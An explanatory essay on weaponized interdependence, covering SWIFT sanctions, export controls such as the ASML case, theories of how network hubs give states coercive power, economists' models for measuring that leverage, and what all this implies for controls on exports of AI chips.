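# Weaponized interdependence: how control of network chokepoints turns into geopolitical coercion, and what that means for AI chips

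## What it means to use a network as a weapon

Weaponized interdependence is a state's use of its authority over the hubs of an international network to gather information on others or cut them off. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Farrell and Newman, introduced the term. One hub is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks around the world use to send one another payment instructions. On 2 March 2022, six days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the European Union prohibited SWIFT from serving seven Russian banks. The banks kept their branches and customers in Russia but lost their ordinary channel to banks abroad.

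SWIFT (the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication) is a member-owned cooperative under Belgian law. It dates from 1973 and replaced the telex machines that banks had used to send instructions for cross-border transfers. By the time of the invasion it linked more than 11,000 banks and carried some 42 million messages a day, according to Stamegna and Boehm's *Russia's war on Ukraine* (2022), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. EU governments had little power over banks in Moscow, but they did have power over SWIFT, which is based in La Hulpe, near Brussels. The ban left out Sberbank, Russia's largest lender, and Gazprombank, because payments for Russian oil and gas ran mainly through those two. It started only on 12 March because SWIFT and others needed time to prepare and the European Commission hoped to limit the harm to European businesses, according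 to *Ukraine* (2022), the Commission's press release on the decision.

### Hubs, chokepoints and the tools of pressure

A hub is a point in a network, such as a firm, system or place, that a very large share of the traffic passes through. SWIFT is a hub for payment messages. A chokepoint is a hub or an input that users cannot replace in the short run, so whoever controls it can cut them off. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), the economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger apply a similar test, under which a country holds a chokepoint if it controls a dominant share of some input in the target's economy and the target has trouble finding an alternative. A search engine may be a hub that handles most of a country's searches, but it fails this test and makes a poor weapon because users can switch to another in a minute.

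Other chokepoints are products rather than networks that carry traffic. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print very narrow circuits on silicon wafers, and chipmakers need such a machine to produce the fastest processors. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell one to a Chinese customer for $150 million. ASML never named the buyer, but press reports said it was SMIC, China's biggest specialist chipmaker. American officials tried to stop the sale, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. US rules at the time covered a foreign-made machine if American parts made up more than 25 percent of its value. The US Commerce Department audited ASML's machine and, according to one of Reuters' sources, found that the American share was below that threshold.

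The United States could not order ASML to act, as the EU could order SWIFT, so it needed the Dutch government to agree to block ASML's sale to China. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to do so when they met in June 2019, and in July Rutte received an intelligence report at the White House on what might follow if China got the technology. The export licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

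The SWIFT ban was a sanction. A sanction is the deliberate withdrawal of ordinary trade or financial relations, or the threat of it, to punish a state, firm or person or to change what they do. A primary sanction restricts dealings with the target itself. For example, the American embargo on Cuba, which President Kennedy proclaimed in 1962, is a primary sanction that is still in force. American use of sanctions grew more than tenfold between 2000 and 2021, according to *Economic Sanctions* (2024), a briefing by Krulikowski, an economist at the US International Trade Commission.

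Secondary sanctions are penalties on foreign firms for dealing with a sanctioned party, even where the sanctioning state has no direct authority over the deal. Such a deal may be legal in the countries where the two parties do business (CNAS, *Sanctions by the Numbers*, 2021). When the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some with no presence in America. Farrell and Newman attribute the force of the threat largely to America's place in the global financial network, since a company that needs dollars and American banks has to weigh access to them against its Iranian customers. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet".

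The ASML case centred on an export control, a rule that certain goods, software or knowledge may leave a country only with a government licence, which often sets conditions on what the buyer may do. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles licences for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the GAO, the US government's audit office, describes the procedure. After a firm applies, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may each review the application and recommend that the bureau approve it, deny it or send it back without action. A dispute procedure settles disagreements. After the goods ship, the bureau can check what the buyer does with them.

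Much therefore depends on officials' judgement in each case, and their decisions can change while the rule stays the same. Officials at the reviewing departments told GAO that the bureau had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. The bureau replied that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms.

Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, today comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Because chips are physical goods, a government that licenses their export can limit how much compute a foreign buyer gets. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies sought American permission to ship 3.4 million advanced AI chips to Chinese firms, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to congressional figures in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

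Much economic pressure doesn't depend on controlling a network hub. A government that raises tariffs, for example, is restricting access to its own market. In a 2020 interview for The Wilson Quarterly's *Panopticons and Chokepoints*, Farrell said that China then relied mostly on standard coercion of this kind, such as restricting access to Chinese customers. The political scientist Daniel Drezner complains in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that commentators now call almost anything "weaponized", often to attract attention or inflate a threat.

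### Why mutual gains can still give power

Liberal thinkers long held that trade restrains states. Drezner traces the idea from Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* through Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion* to *Power and Interdependence* by Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. They reasoned that a quarrel that interrupts trade between two countries hurts both, so both have a reason to avoid one. Later writers added that globalisation spreads power among many firms and countries, which leaves any single state less able to exploit the ties. Some always doubted this, including realists, who expected more contact between states to produce more friction. Drezner also suggests that scholars could see dependence might be lopsided, but few minded because the United States stood to gain from it during the decades when this literature flourished.

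The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) examines how Nazi Germany arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. Hirschman accepted that both sides gain from voluntary trade, but argued that it can still be politically harmful because one country may need the trade much more than the other.

Suppose a large country has an income of 1,000, a small neighbour has an income of 100, and the trade between them is worth 10 to each. Ending that trade would cost the large country 1 percent of its income and the small one 10 percent. The large country can absorb that loss, so it can threaten to stop trading unless the small country grants a concession. The small country is better off giving way as long as the concession costs it less than 10. If it finds another partner who would make up 8 of the 10, its loss from a break falls to 2, and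 so does the most it would concede. The large country's power in this example comes from the small country's lack of an alternative, which is also what makes a hub or an input a chokepoint.

Hirschman called this the "influence effect". He also described a "supply effect", in which a country uses trade to build up stocks and shift its dealings toward reliable partners, so that others have less power over it. The economist Barry Eichengreen writes in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* that the book "sank like a stone" and drew one brief summary in a political science journal. He now sees both effects everywhere, in American tariffs and export controls that extract investment and market access from other countries, and in the rare earths that governments stockpile to protect themselves.

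Liberal scholars accepted that a country without substitutes for its imports was exposed. The dispute is over how common and lasting that exposure is. Keohane and Nye expected the world economy to have several possible hubs and the gaps between countries to narrow as new connections formed, while Farrell and Newman think networks tend to concentrate and stay that way. Hirschman's small country can look for another trading partner, but when a bank is cut off from SWIFT, most of its possible partners still use it. Drezner regards this as the main difference between network power and the older kind, because a country has more ways out of a lopsided relationship with one partner than out of a system that nearly everybody uses.

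### Safety, strategy and bargaining

Governments can use the same control for different purposes. Suppose a company needs an export licence from its government to ship 10,000 AI chips to a data-centre operator abroad.

Using a control for safety means using it to prevent catastrophic harm, under a rule that would apply to anyone posing the same danger. Officials might refuse the licence because the operator plans to train a model that could help people make biological weapons and has no safeguards against that. They would also refuse an operator in an allied country with the same plan and no safeguards. If the foreign operator added proper safeguards and let inspectors confirm them, it would get its chips.

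In strategic use, the government wants to keep a rival state behind. Officials refuse an operator in a rival country 10,000 more chips because the chips would help that country catch up in AI. The operator's safeguards don't affect the decision, and an operator in a friendly country with no safeguards may get the same chips within weeks.

When officials use a control for bargaining, they trade approvals for concessions or money. They delay a license application until the other government lowers its tariff on their country's farm exports, or they approve it on condition that the exporter hands over a share of the sale. Once they get the concession or the money, the operator's plans and nationality no longer matter much.

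The uses differ in what would turn a refusal into an approval. For safety use it is a change in the buyer's conduct, and for bargaining use it is payment. A strategic refusal may last as long as the rivalry does. Under these definitions, keeping chips out of a rival's weapons programmes is strategic use, however good the reasons, because the rule depends on who the buyer is. American export controls already work partly this way. GAO gives the example of an item that the government might withhold from an adversary but allow to an ally.

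Real measures seldom have one use. A refusal on safety grounds also slows the rival whose operator wanted the chips, and officials may welcome both results. Ministers may then discover that the rival would make large concessions to have the refusal lifted. Drift is the movement of a control from the purpose that justified it to other purposes, and in practice it happens as the mix of purposes changes. In the invented case, this could happen without any change to the control's wording. Officials might turn the operator down in the first year because it will not admit inspectors. In the third year it admits them, but officials still refuse because of the rivalry. In the fifth year they approve the shipment and drop the inspections after the rival government agrees to buy aircraft.

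Drift can happen without bad faith, since a new minister may care about different things. But if officials cared only about the rivalry from the start and spoke of safety because it sounded better, the control's purpose never changed and the safety justification was a pretext. Outsiders have trouble telling these cases apart because governments rarely explain individual licences. The Dutch foreign ministry would not discuss specific cases with Reuters, which described the release of the American figures on chip licences in 2026 as unusual.

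Using chip controls against catastrophic risks from AI therefore raises two questions. The first is whether governments would repurpose the controls for rivalry or trade bargaining. The second is whether repurposing leads other countries to decouple, meaning that they lastingly reduce their dependence by building or joining an alternative. The questions are linked because a country that expects controls to be repurposed has a reason to look for another supplier before anyone refuses it chips, and refusing chips to a dangerous buyer achieves little if the buyer can get good ones elsewhere.

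Eichengreen thinks Hirschman's theory predicts this reaction, and cites China's own cross-border payment system, in which about 1,700 banks now take part directly or indirectly. Farrell was more doubtful in 2020. He told The Wilson Quarterly that the United States and China would each pull back somewhat to protect themselves, but that they could not fully disentangle their economies, and that few people who talked of decoupling had worked out what it would involve.

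## How networks grow hubs, and which states can use them

How easily a country can leave a network depends partly on how the network grew, which is where Farrell and Newman begin their theory. Following network science, they treat a network as nodes, such as banks or computers, joined by ties. They argue that firms seeking profit tend to build networks in which a few nodes have far more ties than the rest. Governments later discover that some of the best-connected nodes are on their territory or subject to their laws.

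### How hubs grow

Hubs form partly through preferential attachment, the tendency of newcomers to connect to nodes that already have many ties. Suppose Bank A is linked to three other banks, which have no links to one another. A fifth bank arrives and sets up one link. If it were equally likely to choose any of the four, A's chance would be one in four. If each bank's chance is instead proportional to the links it already has, A's chance is three in six, because A has three links and the others have one each.

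After 100 new banks join in this way, one at a time, A has about 6 links on average with random choice and about 18 with preferential attachment. After 10,000 newcomers, the averages are about 11 and about 180. In the network that grew by preferential attachment, roughly two-thirds of the banks still have only one link, and fewer than one in a thousand has 50 or more. A's size in this example comes from its head start of two links, not from better service.

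Real networks concentrate around hubs for other reasons too. Many services become more valuable to each user as others join, which economists call a network effect. A bank joins a messaging system because its partners use it, which gives other banks more reason to join. Running a network from a centre is also cheaper, because connecting 100 banks directly to one another would take 4,950 lines, while connecting them through a central exchange would take 100. Firms at the centre learn more because they have more information and business relationships, and other firms connect to them to benefit from that knowledge.

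Farrell and Newman cite studies of trade and banking in which the United States and the United Kingdom have exceptionally many connections. They attribute the location of the hubs partly to timing, since the latest wave of globalisation came while American and other Western firms led innovation. Farrell told the Japan Economic Foundation in 2022 that China's international economy took off only after it joined the World Trade Organization, and that the important networks were already in place by then.

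Drezner thinks ignorance is part of the reason governments let their banks and phone companies join networks that another state could turn against them. American officials took a long time to see what they could do with the financial network, and some in the Treasury at first resisted using it for sanctions because they thought this would be counterproductive. Other countries did not worry because nobody was threatening them. They were also less wary because private firms and nonprofits built the main networks in finance and on the internet. Countries are warier of a pipeline that belongs to a foreign government, and Drezner notes that states have had little success in weaponizing energy and transport networks.

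When the older networks spread, few people were thinking about their strategic uses. People now recognize those uses, which is why Farrell expects China to have trouble building global hubs of its own.

### Why users stay

Once a hub is established, users find it hard to leave even for a better service, which economists call lock-in. Suppose a bank has 1,000 partners, all on the same messaging system, and gets a benefit worth 1 a year from each partner it can reach. The system charges 100 a year, and a rival charges 20. If everyone moved, every bank would gain 80 a year, but a bank that moved alone would pay 20 and reach nobody. A bank gains by switching only if more than 460 of its partners switch too. At exactly 460, its benefit minus the fee would be 440 on either system.

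Each bank therefore waits for the others, and a challenger has to get hundreds of customers to switch at about the same time. Farrell and Newman give Facebook as an example. Rivals offered products that seemed better or intruded less on privacy, but users had little reason to switch unless they knew their friends were switching too.

If a bank can belong to both systems, paying 120 to reach everybody beats staying only in the old one once more than 20 partners have left it for the new one. Lock-in is therefore weaker where users can afford a second membership. Farrell and Newman claim only that networks resist change in the short to medium term, and they expect users to leave when staying costs more than it brings.

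A government that controls a hub has reason to resist other countries' attempts to find a second source, and it does so, according to *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper on Hungary's bet on electric-vehicle batteries.

### Which governments can use a hub

To use a hub, a government needs authority over it and domestic institutions that are able and allowed to act. The authority may be physical, because the equipment is on the government's territory, or legal, because its courts and regulators can give the operator orders.

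The United States has such an institution for finance in the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces sanctions. The European Union had no equivalent in 2019, and it could impose sanctions only if its members agreed unanimously. Its privacy laws also limit the data that commercial internet providers may collect and store, so European governments have less data to search. Such institutions change slowly, partly because citizens and firms fear that a government will use new powers against them.

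A government that meets both conditions can gain from a hub in two ways. One is the panopticon effect, the advantage of watching what passes through the hub. Farrell and Newman named it after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one or a few people could observe everyone else. The government does not have to do all the spying itself, because the hub's operator already collects the records for its own business. Britain had a similar advantage before the First World War, when, as the historian Harold James describes, its central place in trade, finance and insurance showed its military planners where strategic goods were going and how they might interrupt the shipments.

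The chokepoint effect is the advantage a government gains by denying, or threatening to deny, access to a hub. It is strongest where there are only one or two hubs, since the government then has few operators to command. A government can use one hub against many targets at once, whereas an army can be in only one place at a time. Drezner (2026), in *Network and Structural Power*, points out that cutting off one country does not weaken the threat to cut off another. Cutting off access is harder to hide than surveillance, which can go on for years without the network's users knowing. When a government cuts off a bank, every other bank learns that it could be cut off too.

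Combining authority with institutions gives the theory's predictions:

| Authority over the hub | Institutions able and allowed to act | Institutions weak or restricted by law |
|---|---|---|
| One government holds it | It can watch and cut off | It may be able to watch but not cut off, or the reverse, or neither |
| Several governments share it | They can watch and cut off while they agree | Action may depend on pressure from a partner with stronger institutions |
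| The government has none | It cannot use the hub, though it can still use tariffs and other pressure | It cannot use the hub |

The United States and the EU shared authority over SWIFT, since both could put pressure on it. On the internet, the United States held authority largely alone. It could make its technology companies hand over records, but in Farrell and Newman's account it lacked the institutions to order them to shut other states out.

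America had the same market and army in both cases, so size alone cannot explain why it could help cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT but could not cut states off from the internet.

### Would the gaps close?

Keohane and Nye accepted, as a "first approximation", that the United States looked like a hub, but thought it a mistake to picture the world as the hub and spokes of an American empire. They expected the gaps between countries to narrow as new connections filled what network scholars call structural holes, where two parties can reach each other only through a middleman. In the example of the four banks, there is a structural hole between B and C because they are linked only through A. If B and C open a direct line, they no longer depend on A to deal with each other. Under preferential attachment, however, newcomers keep connecting to A, so more banks come to depend on it.

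Which side is right therefore depends on where new ties go, and that differs between networks. Capital markets have behaved more as Farrell and Newman would predict. Drezner cites research showing that the United States became even more central to them after the 2008 financial crisis. Oil has behaved more as Keohane and Nye would expect, with so many buyers and sellers that no state has a single point of control. Farrell and Newman accept this and exclude from their theory commodities that have many suppliers and do not need shared infrastructure.

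Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international relations, pictured world politics as a web in which many paths connect any two points and a state succeeds by finding the right partners for each task. Slaughter calls this "power with", as opposed to "power over". Some states can still have more connections than others. In a 2009 essay that Drezner quotes, Slaughter wrote that "the state with the most connections will be the central player" and expected that state to be the United States. Farrell and Newman disagree with Slaughter about how the central player uses its position, and cite the exclusion of Iran's banks from SWIFT as a plain case of "power over". Yet the United States and the EU had to cooperate to exclude the banks, so "power with" each other gave them "power over" Iran.

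In *The New Network Literature*, a review of the volume edited by Drezner, Farrell and Newman, Stuster (2021) thinks the theory's supporters caricature the liberals. Keohane defined cooperation as a process in which governments use their disagreements to adjust to one another, and that process could include economic coercion short of war. The objection is fair to Keohane, but it doesn't settle which kinds of network become lopsided and stay that way.

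### Objections and replies

In the 2021 volume, the political scientist Bruce Jentleson objected that the theory concentrates on measures of state power and neglects whether a state gets the result it wants. Drezner's introduction to the same book supports this. American financial sanctions had won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela, though secondary sanctions had worked on allies in Europe. Drezner concluded that control of a hub makes a government more likely to attempt coercion but does not guarantee success. A defender can reply that the two conditions concern which states are able to watch others or cut them off, and that success also depends on other things, such as how much the government demands. That reply makes the theory narrower than it first appeared, since the 2019 article said that hubs make it possible to compel other states to change policy.

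A node's importance is also hard to measure. Farrell and Newman introduce it through the number of ties a node has, but a node can have many ties and still be easy to avoid. Stuster notes that their argument depends on betweenness, which measures how far a node serves as a go-between for others with no direct connection. Even betweenness leaves out how well a target could manage if the connection broke. According to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), Hirschman saw that dependence is determined by how well the target could manage, but he and nearly all his successors, including Farrell and Newman, used existing trade flows as a stand-in instead of calculating it.

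Farrell considers substitutes when deciding what counts as weaponized interdependence. In the 2022 interview, he excluded Japan's threat to withhold chemicals that South Korea's electronics industry needed, because South Korea could have found or created another source if it had really wanted to. But this is a judgement about one case and doesn't provide a method for comparing cases.

*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) makes a less convincing criticism, that the theory treats a target's response as a result of its network position and ignores its internal politics. Farrell and Newman did not analyze those politics in detail, but they wrote that a state's ability to resist depends partly on its independence from business interests that want to keep the benefits of a central network. They also expected a rival's national institutions to shape its response.

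Firms also complicate the theory, because they own or run most of the hubs and have their own aims. SWIFT refused a request for its records in 1992 and held out until after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the US Treasury concluded that it could legally subpoena them. That delay fits the theory well, since the hub had existed for decades before a government had the will and the legal means to use it.

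The WikiLeaks case is harder to fit because its target was an organisation that publishes leaked documents, not a state. According to Stuster's description of Natasha Tusikov's chapter in the 2021 volume, payment firms stopped serving the site under American pressure, Amazon disabled its cloud storage and the site lost its domain name. The case suggests that a government without formal power to order a cut-off can sometimes get one by pressuring companies.

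Companies can also seek government involvement. Farrell named Intel as a firm eager for Washington to support domestic chipmaking in ways that would favour Intel over foreign competitors such as Taiwan's TSMC.

The evidence behind the 2019 article was also thin. Farrell and Newman called their two case studies a "plausibility probe", which means a first check on whether a theory fits some real events well enough to deserve a proper test, though they wrote in the abstract that the cases "confirm the framework's expectations". They chose both cases partly for their importance, and in both the United States held a strong position. The internet case also doesn't show whether the United States was unable to cut states off or unwilling to, because American officials thought that an open internet served the country's interests and spread its values.

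The cases added in the 2021 volume gave mixed results. Russia's gas network gave it less hold over Europe than its centrality suggested. Florian Bodamer and Kaija Schilde studied fighter aircraft, which allied states build together in fairly balanced networks. The United States still expelled Turkey from its F-35 programme, and Germany blocked Eurofighter sales to Saudi Arabia. So governments can use networks without a dominant hub, but it costs them more. Replacing the Turkish suppliers of F-35 parts will probably cost more than $1.5 billion. A proper test would need many such networks, including ones in which a government met both conditions but coercion did not occur.

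Later work has also questioned studying one network at a time. In *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Beaumier and Cartwright divide chip production into four linked networks: design, raw materials, manufacturing equipment and assembled chips. A state may be central in one and marginal in another, so it can coerce others while being vulnerable to coercion itself. This extends the theory without contradicting it, since a state's power then depends on whether its rivals control a hub it needs as well as on whether it controls one itself.

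Farrell and Newman, like Drezner, think people now use the term too widely. In *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, their closing chapter to the 2021 volume, they separate sanctions that close a country's own market from those that close a network everyone uses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence* is an example of the wider usage, describing China as having weaponized supply and the United States demand.

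### The 2025 revision

In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought that only the United States and a couple of others, notably the EU and increasingly China, could benefit from weaponized interdependence, though other states might cause disruption. By 2025 they thought that the weapons had spread to other states and that American institutions had become less capable. In the table, the United States still had authority over many hubs but was moving towards the column for weak institutions.

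Farrell had described this kind of weakness in 2022. He told the Japan Economic Foundation that the US government had long kept security and commerce apart for fear of protectionism, so its civil service lacked both the traditions and the institutions to manage economic security well. He thought Japan was in some ways ahead.

Drezner agrees that control of chokepoints has spread. Iran has closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping, and China dominates the processing of critical minerals. But he thinks the United States has become better at using networks after a quarter-century of practice. He sees its weakness in the fact that it has mostly stopped accepting limits on its own conduct, which once reassured other countries.

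Farrell and Newman share that worry. In a passage Drezner quotes, they write that "rapid enshittification has become the organizing principle of U.S. statecraft". The writer Cory Doctorow coined the word for online platforms that treat users well at first and exploit them later. Even so, Farrell and Newman expect American allies to be reluctant to switch to other networks, because doing so is expensive in the short term.

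## How much leverage control of a hub gives

American allies stay in American networks because leaving is expensive. That expense also limits what a government that controls a hub can demand, since users will refuse once obeying would be worse for them than leaving. Hirschman made this argument about a small country's trade with a large one, and economists have since expressed it in formulas that they can apply to data.

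### What a target will accept

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model a government that controls an input which foreign firms use, such as access to international payments. The government makes each firm choose between meeting a costly demand and losing the input. Inside the network, the firm has all its inputs but bears the cost of complying. Outside, it owes nothing and makes do with the suppliers that remain. It complies only if

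profit inside − cost of complying ≥ profit outside.

The government's power over a firm is the most it can demand, which is the gap between the firm's profit with access to the hub and its profit without it. The government might demand that a bank pay a fee or drop its Iranian customers. Like Hirschman's small country, the bank becomes harder to coerce when its alternatives improve, even if it never uses them.

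A government can increase its leverage by making its own service better or the alternatives worse. Clayton and colleagues point out that a country seeking power may therefore sell its exports cheaply, rather than charge more as monopolists are usually advised to, because cheap exports discourage other countries from making the product themselves. They also find that countries that expect coercion build alternatives in advance, and that a dominant country can gain by committing to restraint.

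### Threatening several inputs at once

Suppose a factory buys similar parts from two foreign suppliers. Its future profits are worth 100 if it can deal with both, 80 if it can deal with only one, and nothing if it can deal with neither. Losing one supplier costs it 20, so two separate threats could extract at most 40. A government that can cut off both at once can demand up to 100. If the factory needed both parts to make anything, losing one would cost it 100, and threatening the other would add nothing. Joint threats therefore add the most leverage when the inputs can replace each other.

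*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives another reason, which applies where courts can't make a foreign buyer pay. Suppliers deliver first and rely on the buyer's wish to keep trading with them. In the example, each supplier can safely deliver goods worth up to 20 on credit, because the factory would lose 20 if it defaulted and that supplier stopped delivering. If both suppliers would stop after a default on either, the factory would risk losing 100, so together they can safely deliver up to 100. The factory gains from the larger deliveries, and the government that arranged the joint threat can claim part of the gain. China's Belt and Road Initiative, which lends to developing countries, works partly like this. A government that defaults on a Chinese loan may also lose its supply of Chinese manufactures, so China can lend it more and ask for political concessions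 in return.

A government can also gain more from a demand than the firm loses by complying. When the United States pressed European companies to stop buying equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei, each company bore only its own cost of switching. But telecoms technology becomes more attractive as more firms adopt it, so each switch also made Huawei less attractive in countries that Washington could not press directly.

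### Why the last few percent matter most

A firm loses less outside the network if it can easily replace what the network supplied. Economists measure how easily buyers can substitute one supplier for another with the elasticity of substitution, s. If one supplier raises its price by 1 percent relative to another's, buyers reduce their purchases from it by about s percent relative to the other. A high s means the suppliers are nearly interchangeable.

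Imagine 20 suppliers that charge the same price and split the sales equally. The buyer uses all of them because they differ somewhat, as banks with branches in different countries do. In the standard model, a budget spread over n such suppliers buys n^(1/(s−1)) times as much value as the same budget spent on one. If a government withdraws 19 of the 20, the buyer's effective price therefore rises by a factor of 20^(1/(s−1)). The government's share of the input, w, was 95 percent, and 1/(1−w) is 20, so the factor is

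(1−w)^(−1/(s−1)).

The expression also holds when the suppliers are unequal. With s = 5, it equals the fourth root of 20, about 2.11, a rise of 111 percent.

| Share withdrawn | Price rise if s = 5 | Price rise if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 216% | 9,900% |
| 95% | 111% | 1,900% |
| 85% | 61% | 567% |
| 50% | 19% | 100% |

A government's power rises steeply as its share approaches 100 percent. With s = 5, withdrawing a 99 percent share raises the price by 216 percent, compared with 78 percent for a 90 percent share and 50 percent for an 80 percent share. The newcomer that takes the first points gains little power, since withdrawing a 10 percent share raises the price by less than 3 percent. A country can therefore escape much of one supplier's power by buying a small share from another, without giving the second supplier much power over it.

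The damage also depends on how much the buyer spends on the input. If the input accounts for 5 percent of a firm's costs, and the firm can partly replace it with other things so that this share stays constant, withdrawing 95 percent of the supply multiplies total costs by 2.11^0.05 when s = 5, a rise of 3.8 percent. With s = 2, the rise is 16 percent. If the input is only 1 percent of costs, the rise with s = 5 is 0.8 percent. If the firm can't reduce its use of the input at all, a 5 percent initial share means that costs rise by 5.6 percent with s = 5 and by 95 percent with s = 2.

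### Estimates for the United States and China

To measure power in real economies, Clayton and colleagues divide each country's purchases into finance and everything else, and allow buyers to fall back on domestic suppliers, which no foreign government can cut off. For each sector the price rises by the factor

[1 − m + m(1−w)^((h−1)/(s−1))]^(1/(1−h)),

where m is the share of spending that goes abroad, w is the coercer's share of that foreign spending, and h is the elasticity between domestic and foreign suppliers. Power is then

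4 × [f × ln(finance factor) + (1−f) × ln(factor for everything else)],

where f is the share of finance in total spending. The result is roughly the percentage of profits that the target's firms would lose. The 4 comes from an assumption about returns to scale, under which profits fall by about 4 percent when input costs rise by 1 percent. Profits are only a fifth of income in this setup, so a 10 percent loss of profits is about 2 percent of national income.

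In the formula, s is 6 for goods and other services and 1.78 for finance, and h is half of s. In 2019 the average country spent 5 percent of its total on finance and bought 17 percent of that abroad. The United States and its allies supplied 78 percent of the foreign part. Imports made up 21 percent of the average country's spending on everything else, and the United States and its allies supplied 54 percent of those imports. With these averages, the formula gives a loss of about 7 percent from finance and 11 percent from the rest, so finance accounts for about two-fifths of the power but only a twentieth of spending. For China acting alone, the losses are about 0.2 percent and 2 percent.

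The estimates for individual countries vary widely:

| Coercer and target | Loss from finance | Loss from everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and allies, over the United Arab Emirates | 26.6 | 10.6 | 37.2 |
| US and allies, over Mexico | 8.2 | 17.4 | 25.7 |
| US and allies, over Russia | 1.9 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| US and allies, over China | 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| China, over Vietnam | 0.1 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
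| China, over the United States | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Clayton and colleagues conclude that American power relies on finance and Chinese power on manufacturing. The claim about China is clear. The claim about the United States is true in the sense that finance gives it and its allies far more power than finance's small share of spending would suggest. But among the 25 targets for which the paper lists the allies' combined power, finance accounts for more than half of that power only in the United Arab Emirates.

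The result also depends heavily on the elasticity for finance, which comes from a single study. If that elasticity were 3 instead of 1.78, the average loss from finance would fall from about 7 percent to about 2 percent.

Russia is Clayton and colleagues' main example of how quickly power can shrink. After Western sanctions in 2014, Russia built its own system for bank messages, and the allies' share of its imported financial services fell from about 93 to 84 percent. The allies' financial power over Russia roughly halved. By the formula, the lower share accounts for a loss of only about a third of the original power, and the rest of the drop comes from Russia buying less finance abroad. The underlying data are poor. One source shows the allies' share hardly changing, and Clayton and colleagues say the evidence is not conclusive.

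### Power and negotiation

These estimates include the target's losses but not its ability to retaliate. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, subtract the coercer's own dependence on the target. For each sector, they take the share of a country's imports that comes from a partner and divide it by the sector's trade elasticity, which gives more weight to goods with few substitutes. They then add up the results. The partner's power over the country is this total minus the same total calculated in the other direction.

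Suppose machinery from one partner makes up 10 percent of a country's imports, with an elasticity of 2, and clothing from the same partner makes up another 10 percent, with an elasticity of 10. The country's dependence on the partner is 10/2 + 10/10 = 6. If the country supplies 4 percent of the partner's imports, in goods with an elasticity of 4, the partner's dependence on the country is 4/4 = 1. The partner's power over the country is 6 − 1 = 5, and most of that comes from machinery.

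Liu and Yang compared this measure with newspaper-based records of nonmilitary, nonviolent contacts between governments from 2001 to 2021. When the imbalance between two countries rose by one standard deviation, their contacts and negotiations rose by about 38 percent the next year, or 19 percent measured at the median. These estimates control for the pair's total trade and difference in economic size. To check that diplomacy was not driving the trade, they predicted each pair's imbalance from what the importer bought before 2000 and what the exporter later sold to other countries. Increases in the predicted imbalance were also followed by more contact. The effect was stronger in sectors where substitutes are scarce, as the theory implies.

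This is good evidence that dependence leads governments to hold talks, but it doesn't show which side gets its way in them. Liu and Yang could not observe what would have happened without the talks, and their count includes friendly meetings as well as hostile demands.

By this measure, the United States has less power than the size of its economy would predict, and China has more. This may be partly because the measure is based on trade in goods, which leaves out finance.

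### Fishman's tests

A factory may stop without a few specialised minerals or processors, even though these inputs are hard to see in figures for broad sectors and make up very little of national spending. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, proposes three tests for a true chokepoint: one country or a group of close allies holds a near monopoly, users have no substitute in the short term, and the controlling side can hurt the target badly while suffering little itself.

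In early 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and shops ran out when Beijing restricted exports. But China's large share was not a chokepoint, because American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. Leverage also requires that restricting trade hurt the target much more than the country imposing the restriction. Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and can't quickly find other buyers, but one estimate put the cost of a 25 percent American tariff on Canadian goods at about $700 per American household, and Washington exempted most of those goods.

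Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, pass all three tests for now. China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's supply, and a new mine typically takes nine years to start producing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that America could break China's hold in two years. Fishman considers that optimistic, and thinks even two years is a long time to be exposed. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30 percent of America's supply of neodymium, one of the rare earths, would cut US GDP by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion.

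A higher price can't explain damage on that scale. If America bought all of China's exports and the price tripled, it would pay about $7 billion more. The $600 billion figure makes sense only if factories stop because they can't get magnets at any price, and the damage would shrink as they found other suppliers or redesigned their products.

AI chips also pass the near-monopoly test, since Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market and American export rules also cover other American chipmakers. The substitutes test is harder because it depends on what Chinese companies can make themselves. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, note that withholding ASML's machines gives power only as long as China cannot buy or build something close to them. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse company earnings calls and analysts' reports,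 and found that Chinese firms have responded to the controls by spending more on research.

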